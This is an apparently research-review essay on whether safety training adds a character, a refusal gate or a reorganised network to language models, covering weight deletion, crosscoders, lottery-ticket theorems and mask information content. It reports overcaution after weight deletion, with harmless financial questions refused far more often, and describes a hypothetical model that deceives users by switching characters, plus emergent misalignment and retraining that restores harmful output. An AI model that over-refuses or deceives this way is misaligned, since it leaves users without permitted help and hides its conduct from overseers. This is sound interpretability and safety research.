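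These experiments mostly concern how models become worse. They support the character view of safety training by analogy, assuming that good examples select a good character just as bad examples select a bad one. They also locate characters in activations, not in weights. The personality masks of Ye and colleagues show that selecting particular weights can bring out a character, but they don't show whether different kinds of emergent misalignment depend on the same weights.

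### What a character leaves unexplained

Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant does not explain everything. In their view, later training can teach new abilities, such as the exact syntax for using software tools, and models sometimes fall out of character or play the character badly. They count it as bad acting when a model that is good at mathematics states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Allowing for bad acting makes the view harder to refute, because a critic cannot easily tell whether a model is playing a character badly or not playing one at all.

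Refusal is one of the places where they see something new. They cite studies that found features specific to trained models. These features made up under 1% of the total in one case, and they often concern refusal or the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They also allow that training might add a "content filter" to an otherwise unchanged simulation of characters. Such a filter is effectively a gate, so the character view and the gate view can both be true of the same model.

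Safe behaviour also appears where the Assistant is not speaking. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening lines of instructions for making anthrax, with no user and no assistant, it always changed the subject. In another test, the model had to continue a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas its base model usually treated the two as about equally likely. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, but they also consider that the network as a whole may have acquired its own preferences.

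That possibility matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a pretrained character. In the reweighting formula, the base probabilities matter less as β shrinks relative to the reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with β at zero the objective does not include the base model. Enough training of this kind might produce a system that pursues goals no character in the pretraining text had.

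A model might also deceive users in a small way through its choice of character. In an example by Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

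Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that characters will still explain most goal-directed behaviour. Later training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to meet the training goal than developing something new. They expect the first reason to weaken as training grows. They are less sure about the second, which might fail if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting raw data from industrial sensors. They had the impression that characters did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, though developers greatly increased this later training that year, but they did not measure it. They think character-based explanations could plausibly become much less useful.

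## The case that safety training reorganises the network

The reorganisation view is that safety training changes which parts of the network do which jobs, while the character view leaves open which weights produce the assistant's behaviour. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows that weights changed but not what the changes do, so it cannot establish whether the network was reorganised. Better evidence comes from deleting weights from base and aligned models to see what each loses, and from comparing the features the two models use.

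### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for writing harmful answers but for little else. Their approach resembles how neurologists infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged.

They ran harmful requests and answers through a model and measured the loss L, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable. Each weight W then gets the score

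I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over the examples. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W), so a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answer. Mallya and colleagues used the same quantity to adjust their masks step by step, whereas Orgad and colleagues compute it once and delete weights accordingly.

In the unit with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, suppose all inputs are 1 and the loss falls by one for each unit the output rises. The scores are then −2, 1 and −0.5. The first and third weights support the answer, the first more strongly, and the second works against it. A ranking that ignored the sign would put the second weight ahead of the third.

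Many weights that support harmful answers also matter for ordinary tasks. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign because a strong influence in either direction might matter. They deleted only the weights that ranked high for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they deleted the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, except any that were also in the top 0.07% for harmless tasks.

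This left about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters. Deleting them sharply reduced harmful output in three aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though by varying amounts, even in tests where the models could not refuse. On requests from the dataset that had supplied the scores, the models' harmfulness fell by 82 to 95%, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than five points. On requests from another dataset, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, still scored 0.46.

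Scores on most standard tests of general ability fell only a little. Instruction following declined most, partly because the models had become too cautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions but often apologised first.

Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed almost nothing, and deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful output less. Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose. When they applied it to factual knowledge, trivia scores and harmful output fell together. Factual knowledge therefore seems to be more entangled with the rest of the network than the ability to write harmful answers.

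Different kinds of harm share many of these weights. Removing the weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded examples that fit both the category used to find the weights and the one used for testing. The weights for harmful answers barely overlapped with those for trivia.

### Separation grows with alignment

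An ability is separable, in this sense, if deleting weights can remove it with little damage to other abilities. Orgad and colleagues deleted different numbers of weights from each model and recorded the largest drop in harmful output that kept the loss of TriviaQA accuracy within a fixed limit. With a limit of five points, harmful output fell by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in its base model. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 66% and 18%.

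The Qwen2.5 base models were an exception. Their harmful output fell by about 93%, almost as much as in their aligned versions. These base models already refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48% of cases, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining text included alignment data. But Olmo 3 refused or gave warnings in 45% of cases after the middle stage of its pretraining, and its harmful output fell by only 46%, so a base model that often refuses is not always separable.

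Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 show when the separation develops. In this table, the limit is ten points of TriviaQA accuracy, and answers that only warn the user count as refusals.

| Training stage | Refusals before and after deletion | Drop in harmful output | Drop when the model cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 33% → 8% | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Middle stage | 45% → 13% | 54.7% | Not tested |
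| Long-context stage | 50% → 50% | 77.6% | Not tested |
| SFT | 46% → 96% | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 79% → 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% → 98% | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, deleting the weights worked largely by making the model refuse more, and more than half the effect disappeared when the model could not refuse. After DPO, the deletion also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment first installs a refusal gate and that further training then concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights. They call this concentration mechanistic compression.

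A model can change in this way without gaining or losing any ability. Suppose a unit receives the same signal through two weights of 1. Its output would be the same if the weights were 2 and 0. Deleting one weight halves the output in the first case but can reduce it to zero in the second. Training that changed the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 would not change the model's answers, but it would make an ability that depends on the unit easier to remove.

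In Latif and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3's behaviour improved mostly during SFT, so the deeper change in its organisation seems to have come after the model was already much safer.

The comparison also counts against the subnetwork view. Deleting weights is a form of masking that keeps nearly all of the network. If Llama's base model contained a safe subnetwork of this kind, a similar mask should have worked on it. But the best mask reduced harmful output by only 57%, even when it was allowed to lower accuracy by up to twenty points. A mask trained over many steps might do better than one based on a single round of scores, so this evidence applies only to masks that are easy to find.

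Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. Mistral's instruction-tuned model, which had no explicit safety training, showed a drop of only 12% within the five-point limit when it could not refuse. This suggests that instruction tuning alone is not enough, although Mistral differs from the other models in many ways. In Olmo 3, separation had already increased considerably by the end of pretraining. Separation also increases with model size, and the smallest of the aligned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none.

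The ten-point limit is generous for Olmo 3 as well, since the model initially answered only about 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a five-point limit and refusal excluded, the drop was 83% after DPO and 73% after reinforcement learning. The big difference between SFT and DPO remains, but safety examples may not have caused it, because Olmo 3's DPO data covered much more than safety. Researchers could test this by running DPO on the same SFT model twice, separately, with and without the safety pairs, and comparing the results.

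### Producing harm and recognising it

After the deletion, models tended to refuse anything that mentioned harm. Llama refused every request to explain why something was harmful, up from half before. When Orgad and colleagues prevented these refusals, most of the ability to explain remained. The quality of Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and the quality of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

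The researchers then looked for the weights behind refusing, explaining and recognising harm. The overlap between any two sets they compared was at most 0.033, so these abilities seem to depend on largely different weights. The division is less clean in Llama, where they found no way to remove the recognition of harm without damaging the model's general use of language.

A small amount of retraining on harmful examples restored much of the lost output. The model had therefore kept most of the relevant knowledge and mainly lost the ability to use it in answers. The recovery was incomplete, since some of the new answers looked like harmful responses but contained nothing usable.

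The same study also supports the gate view. Orgad and colleagues write that safety training "builds and calibrates a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities". They found that a band of five to seven consecutive layers accounts for refusal about as well as the whole network does. No quarter of the layers was enough to account for harmful answers in any model, and half was enough only in Llama. Refusal thus sits roughly in one place, which fits the gate view, while producing harmful answers depends on a few weights scattered across many layers.

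Safety training could both put a gate in front of unmodified capabilities and reorganise the network, if the two claims concern different things. Knowledge about harm and the ability to recognise it may stay much as they were behind the gate, while the job of writing harmful answers moves onto fewer weights. Those weights are necessary for the job but not sufficient. A model that keeps only them collapses, because writing any answer also requires general language abilities.

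Orgad and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. They used training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They trained a copy of a model on one of these and scored the weights on the bad answers it gave. Then they deleted the highest-scoring weights from the original model and gave it the same narrow training. It learned to give the bad advice just as well, but its answers on other subjects were misaligned much less often.

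Deleting the weights found with one kind of advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another, so different routes to emergent misalignment seem to share weights as well as persona features. Deleting the weights for harmful answers had a much smaller and less consistent effect. This agrees with the earlier finding that complying with harmful requests is a different failure from having a malicious character.

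### Comparing two models feature by feature

Deleting weights shows what a model depends on but not which concepts it has gained. Researchers look for those with a crosscoder, a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. For each piece of text it lists the active features and their strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses this one list to reconstruct the activations of both models. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is

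base activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

where dⱼ is the direction that stands for feature j in each model. Training allows only a few features to be active at a time. If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of a million features, four to five thousand seemed exclusive to the base model and about as many to the fine-tuned one. Most of these were hard to interpret. Nearly all the others pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model used these old concepts in new ways. According to a later note in Anthropic's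 Transformer Circuits Thread, such features often respond to a single token in a specific context, which makes them less likely to be important new uses of general concepts.

Many of the apparently new features may not be new either. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep few features active. The penalty for each active feature is proportional to the combined length of its two directions. When a concept is present but weak in the base model, shrinking the base direction to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

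One test for these artefacts measures how much a supposedly chat-only feature helps to reconstruct each model's activations. If the feature helps equally with both, it is not specific to the chat model. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test.

A second crosscoder kept the strongest features in each batch of text and did not penalise length. Most of its chat-only features passed. Several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another to a hostile remark about French people but not to a question about building a bomb. Others respond when the user states something false or asks about the model's feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

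These features affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took activations from the base model, added chat features to them, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They split the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model into a more specific half and a less specific half. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct mattered at least as much as everything it had learned.

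The study covers only the middle layer of small models, and the chat training it examines teaches much besides safety. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text.

The number of new features also depends on the type of crosscoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue that the standard design is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more. They built a version that reserves some features for each model. On artificial data where they knew which features belonged to only one model, this version found more of those features than the standard design but usually also gave more false positives. A count from any one crosscoder is therefore a poor estimate of how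 much fine-tuning has added.

A model can also contain a feature that is inactive but still has an effect when strengthened. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a crosscoder to detect the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. As a check, they compared a model with an identical copy, and the method found no notable differences. In models with emergent misalignment, it found one feature for misaligned answers and another for refusal. Strengthening either feature also had the corresponding effect in the model before narrow fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had apparently activated something already there.

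In another model, which had acquired a preference for cats, the match was looser. Strengthening the relevant feature in the original model made it talk more about animals in general, but with no clear preference for cats. In most of these experiments the original model had already gone through instruction and safety training, so they do not show whether refusal features exist in a base model. Kissane and colleagues tested base models, and adding the chat model's refusal direction worked in two of them. This is compatible with the chat-only refusal features in Gemma 2 2B, because a crosscoder records which signals a model produces by itself, whereas adding a direction tests whether later layers respond to a signal from outside.

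### What counts as new

Safety training can change a network in three ways. It can add a feature, which is a signal that the aligned model produces and the base model does not. It can add a connection, so that one existing feature influences another that it did not influence before. It can also rearrange the weights, so that different weights perform an existing function, even if the output stays the same.

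The first two can be closely related, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, found features for "harmful requests" that are active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. These features draw on many others that represent particular kinds of harm and are active mainly in ordinary pretraining text. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning combined concepts from pretraining into a new abstraction.

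Whether this abstraction counts as a new feature depends on the test. With a crosscoder, it would count as new if no matching signal appeared in the base model. Jain and colleagues' linear-readout test from 2023 could give the opposite answer. If the base model already has features for weapons, poisons and fraud, a readout can detect "harmful request" by adding them up, so by that test the feature already existed. Fine-tuning would then have contributed the connections that add these features and those that lead from the sum to a refusal.

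Fine-tuning may change the connections between a network's components more than the components themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared successive checkpoints during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. It found that connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to their initial numbers. None of the studies discussed here reports a comparable figure for safety training.

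Masks can produce some of this novelty. Removing a weight that cancels another can expose a hidden connection. A mask can also concentrate a function by switching off redundant weights, but changing two weights of 1 to 1 and 0 halves the output. In Olmo 3, the function became concentrated without much loss. When refusal was not a factor, the finished model scored 0.62 for harmfulness, compared with 0.70 for the earliest checkpoint under a similar test. This suggests that training changed some of the remaining weights to compensate, which a mask cannot do.

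## Does a working mask show that the ability was already there?

Making a frozen base model refuse by applying a mask, without changing the value of any weight, does not by itself show that the model already had the ability to refuse. The experiments that favour the subnetwork view all rely on that inference. Masks have also turned networks with random weights, which had no abilities to find, into good image classifiers. A series of theorems explains how this is possible.

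### A theorem about random networks

The theorems grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could match the whole network if trained alone. In the strong version, some subnetwork already works with its random weights, without training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of this version.

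The theorem covers simple networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The target network has l layers and bounded weights, and a second network has 2l layers and weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. If the second network is wide enough for a chosen error ε and a small failure probability δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ it contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε for every input vector of length 1 or less. The bound on the target's weights prevents its layers from lengthening the vectors that pass through them, which keeps small errors from growing.

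The target can be any network of this form. It could classify digits or, in principle, tell harmful sentences from harmless ones.

### Building a weight out of random numbers

In their proof, Malach and colleagues copy the target network one weight at a time. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random network has 0.62, −0.35 and 0.17 as candidates to replace it. They keep the closest, 0.17, and mask the others. Getting reliably close takes a huge number of candidates. Halving the allowed error roughly quadruples that number, because each copy passes through an intermediate neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights must both be right.

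In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) keep several numbers and let the network add them up. In the example, 0.62 and −0.35 make 0.27, which is much closer to 0.30 than 0.17 is. Ten numbers have 1,024 possible sums, counting the empty one, and near the middle of their range these sums are typically only a few thousandths apart. Each additional number doubles the number of sums and roughly halves the gaps between them, so the number of candidates needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). A ReLU unit blocks negative values, so the construction uses one group of neurons for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

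For a target with l layers of width d, the proof by Malach and colleagues needs a random network wider by a factor of about d⁴l², while the proof by Pensia and colleagues needs a factor of only about log(dl). Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found a similar improvement by combining random weights somewhat like binary digits. For a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, they calculate that the older bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ random neurons per target weight, while theirs requires 630.

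Pensia and colleagues also tried the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each of its 397,000 weights, they used a solver to find the best subset of about 21 random numbers. The rebuilt network classified 97.19% of the test digits correctly, the same as the original.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to attention layers and to transformers without normalisation layers. Current language models have normalisation layers, so the result does not quite cover them.

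### Choosing the mask can be the learning

A random network has learned nothing, so anything it can do once masked must come from the choice of mask. In the digit experiment, the solver looked up each trained weight and picked random numbers that added up to it. The learning had happened in the original classifier, and the mask stored the result in another form.

Pensia and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the size of the random network by counting masks. A network with m weights has 2^m masks. For every possible target to have a close copy among the masked networks, there must be at least as many masks as distinguishable targets. Recording the d² weights of a linear layer to precision ε takes about d² · log₂(1/ε) bits, so m must be at least of that order. Since a mask has one bit per weight, it needs roughly as many bits as a description of the target itself.

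In the worst case, searching for a mask is no easier than training. Malach and colleagues show that an efficient method for finding the best mask would also solve a training problem that theorists believe has no efficient solution. For networks whose weights can only be on or off, Orseau and colleagues write that "pruning is as hard as learning." In practice, gradient descent often finds good masks, just as it often finds good weights.

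A mask over a pretrained model may therefore work either because the model already had the ability or because the search for the mask created it.

### What pretraining contributes

Defenders of the subnetwork view can reply that these theorems allow a very large network and any mask. If pretraining has already built the ability, a working mask should take fewer bits to specify and fewer examples to find than it would over random weights, and it should be able to work with a smaller part of the network.

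Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested part of this on the language model BERT. They learned masks over its neurons for three tasks: tagging parts of speech, identifying grammatical links between words (parsing), and finding names. They repeated this after replacing BERT's weights with random ones, either everywhere or everywhere except in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. They also fine-tuned each version for comparison. The scores are out of 100.

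| Task and method | Pretrained | Random except word embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

For parsing, the mask scored 47 points higher on the pretrained model than on the fully random one, while fine-tuning scored only 15 points higher. Masks are therefore worse than fine-tuning at teaching a network something new, so their success on a pretrained model is better evidence that the ability was already there. This evidence is weaker for part-of-speech tagging, because a word's part of speech is often predictable from the word alone. A mask over mostly random weights reached 87.5 on that task, so a high score is weak evidence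 of what pretraining taught the masked layers.

Cao and colleagues also measured how small a mask could be. BERT has 72 equal square blocks of weights, and a 72-bit mask that could only switch whole blocks on or off still gave high accuracy for parts of speech and parsing. 72 bits seems too little information to teach a network grammar. However, each experiment also trained a new output layer, which is not counted in the 72 bits, and some of the learning may have happened there.

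Sparsity matters too. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, point out that the masks in the logarithmic theorems keep a large share of the random weights. They calculated what happens when a mask may keep only k of the n random numbers available for a target weight. The number needed is then roughly

n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n)

where c is a constant and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the average number of bits per entry needed to record a mask in which a share p of the entries are ones. H is 1 when the mask keeps half the numbers and 0.063 when it keeps 0.74% of them. The sparser mask therefore needs about 16 times as many random numbers to choose from. So if a very sparse mask works in a network of fixed size, that is better evidence for a pretrained ability than if a dense one does.

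### Removing whole neurons

The refusal masks of Yu and colleagues could only switch off whole rows of a weight matrix, whereas the masks in Malach and colleagues' theorem can remove single weights. That restriction should make it harder to create a new ability by masking. Malach and colleagues prove a result that supports this, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

In such a network, each hidden neuron responds to a fixed random pattern in the input. Removing neurons changes which patterns count towards the output but not the patterns themselves. Malach and colleagues show that this is about as powerful as keeping the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Earlier work showed that training only the output weights cannot efficiently copy even a single ReLU neuron, because the number of random neurons or the size of the output weights may have to grow exponentially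 with the number of inputs. Removing individual weights instead of whole neurons avoids this limit.

However, the limit applies to copying a function across a whole range of inputs. Malach and colleagues also prove that removing neurons is enough to fit a finite list of examples that meets a mild condition. If the labels are yes or no, a wide enough random network has a subset of neurons that labels every example correctly. A mask over neurons could therefore memorise its training prompts even if the network had no relevant ability.

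The limit also weakens in deeper networks. *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale, 2023) shows that a deep random network can be made to copy any sufficiently smaller one by removing whole neurons and regular blocks of weights. The random network must be larger by a polynomial factor rather than a logarithmic one. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the result for one hidden layer does not rule out that a row mask created its refusals.

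### How much a refusal mask can hold

Each of these 32 layers has 32,768 rows that the mask can switch off: 14,336 in the gate matrix, 14,336 in the up matrix and 4,096 in the down matrix. The whole model has 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576. Yu and colleagues report a density of 0.74% for their refusal mask. If that is the share of rows it keeps, specifying the mask takes about

1,048,576 × H(0.0074) ≈ 66,000 bits

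or 8 kilobytes. Their appendix lists 10,376 rows for the same model, which is 0.99% of the total and would take about 84,000 bits, or 10.5 kilobytes.

A plain list of 1,400 English words would fill 8 kilobytes. The mask therefore can't contain the vocabulary and grammar that a refusal requires, let alone knowledge of chemistry or fraud. Those must come from the pretrained weights, including the attention layers, which the mask leaves intact.

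The mask is large enough to store the decision to refuse, so its size is compatible with both explanations. Yu and colleagues trained it on 100 prompts, which gives it about 660 bits per prompt. Recording whether to refuse a prompt takes one bit, and a rule such as "begin every answer with an apology" takes a few hundred bits even when written out.

The 66,000 bits are also only an upper limit on what the mask had to contribute. If a share q of all masks of this size would work, one could list the masks in a fixed random order and give the position of the first that works, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. If one mask in a million worked, 20 bits would be enough. Repeated searches found different masks that produce refusals, so the true number must be below 66,000, but nobody has measured how far below.

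By this measure, the best evidence that a base model can already refuse selectively is that the short "Okay" opening led Olmo 3's base model to refuse most unsafe prompts and few safe ones. The opening is two or three tokens from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so it carries at most about 50 bits and is very unlikely to have taught the model which requests are harmful.

### Controls for a convincing test

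To show that a mask found an ability rather than taught it, researchers would need to repeat the search on random weights with the same number of rows, the same 100 prompts and 50 updates. Yu and colleagues compared their masks with random masks over the pretrained model. That comparison shows that the choice of rows matters, but not whether pretraining made those rows useful.

A fully random version of Llama would almost certainly fail, because it could not write English. A better control would randomise only the MLP layers and keep the attention layers and word embeddings, much as Cao and colleagues kept BERT's embeddings. Another control would train a mask for an arbitrary rule, such as refusing requests with an even number of words and answering the rest. Pretraining is very unlikely to have prepared a model for that rule. If a mask of the same size learned it just as well from 100 prompts,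 the success of the refusal mask would be weak evidence that the ability to refuse was already there.

A mask can memorise examples, so the test should also include kinds of harm that were absent from mask training. Yu and colleagues tested their masks on prompts from another dataset, which rules out simple memorisation, but two datasets of harmful requests usually cover many of the same subjects. A stricter test would leave a whole category, such as fraud, out of mask training and check whether the masked model still refuses such requests.

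Harmless requests are just as important, especially ones that share words with harmful requests. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) offers a useful design. They trained image models to recognise pictures in which one shape is both inside another and touching it, then learned a mask for only one of these conditions, such as "inside". If a model has a separate part for "inside", that part alone should do well on "inside" and badly on "touching", and the model without it should do the reverse. Many of their models showed this pattern, most of them imperfectly.

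For refusal, the isolated part should refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones, and removing it should stop the refusals without damaging other answers. If researchers also trained the mask on harmless requests, it would be learning the distinction from examples, so the comparison with random weights would matter even more.

Finally, repeated searches should produce broadly similar masks. Yu and colleagues' refusal masks matched only partly, with an average overlap of 0.26. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) reported less overlap between masks from three random seeds, in a search of GPT-2 small for weights whose removal suppresses particular facts. Even in the final attention layer, where overlap was higher, it was only about 0.10. Low overlap does not prove that an ability is missing, because a network may have several ways to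 do the same thing. Each search should use its own prompts, because high overlap between searches that share prompts is not conclusive.

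## How much information post-training adds

The size of a mask limits how much information it can add to a network. The same reasoning applies to post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining. If an update of a few hundred bytes can make a base model good at solving mathematics problems, nearly all the mathematics must have been in the model already. In 2026, several groups measured how few bytes are enough. They worked mostly on mathematics, translation and the form of answers, so their results apply to safety only by analogy.

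### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim's hypothesis about safety is a narrower version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The broader hypothesis is that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment then teaches them which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). Zhou's group had found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well.

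The superficial alignment hypothesis didn't define knowledge, capabilities or formats, so people argued about different claims. Supporters pointed out that a few examples, a few trained parameters or a good prompt could be enough to adapt a model. Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025 took the hypothesis to mean that scores should stop rising after a little fine-tuning, and found that on many tasks they kept rising. Chen and colleagues in 2025 counted an ability as superficial only if the model had it after they retrained its output layer, and found that mathematical reasoning didn't meet that standard.

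### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these terms with a quantity they call task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks can be done by a short program with the model, but not without it. What counts as short is a matter of taste and depends on the target score. Both sides could be right, because a few hundred bytes may bring a model most of the way to its best score, while the last few points take megabytes.

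Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs by hand and recorded their lengths and scores. Each program consists of a Python script and the prompt, training examples or adapter weights it loads. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. The language model compresses the prompts and examples, so text it predicts well adds few bits. Every measured length is an upper limit because a shorter program might exist.

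They tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion, on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and instructions that can be checked automatically, such as a word limit (IFEval). Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. The scripts for prompting alone take 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, the prompt accounted for only about 650 bits. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The refusal mask of Yu and colleagues, at up to 66,000 bits, is long compared with these programs of about 4,000 bits.

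Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on mathematics and instruction following. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model needed a program of 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score in mathematics and 3.1 megabytes in instruction following. The SmolLM3 base model's mathematics score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought almost no further gain, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as under a kilobyte. Post-training also raised the scores, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics.

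The estimate of 6.2 gigabytes is almost certainly far too high. That is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so the program probably contained a complete set of fine-tuned weights. A much shorter program could in principle recreate such weights by repeating the training from the compressed mathematics examples, which take up only about 4 megabytes. The fall after post-training is also less surprising than it looks, because the developers of both models included training data for these two tests in post-training, so the finished models had already learned much of what a long program would otherwise have to supply.

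### Mathematics with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower than a kilobyte by shrinking the adapter. An ordinary low-rank adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model trains at least 3 million numbers. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already in W, and the P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the v's. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so 13 of them are enough for an entire model. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes.

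Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store the details of each written solution, because the training signal doesn't distinguish the details that matter from those that don't. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, so the roughly 90,000 rewards in their reinforcement learning run (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes) could have conveyed at most about 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers can hold 208 bits, a tiny fraction of that limit.

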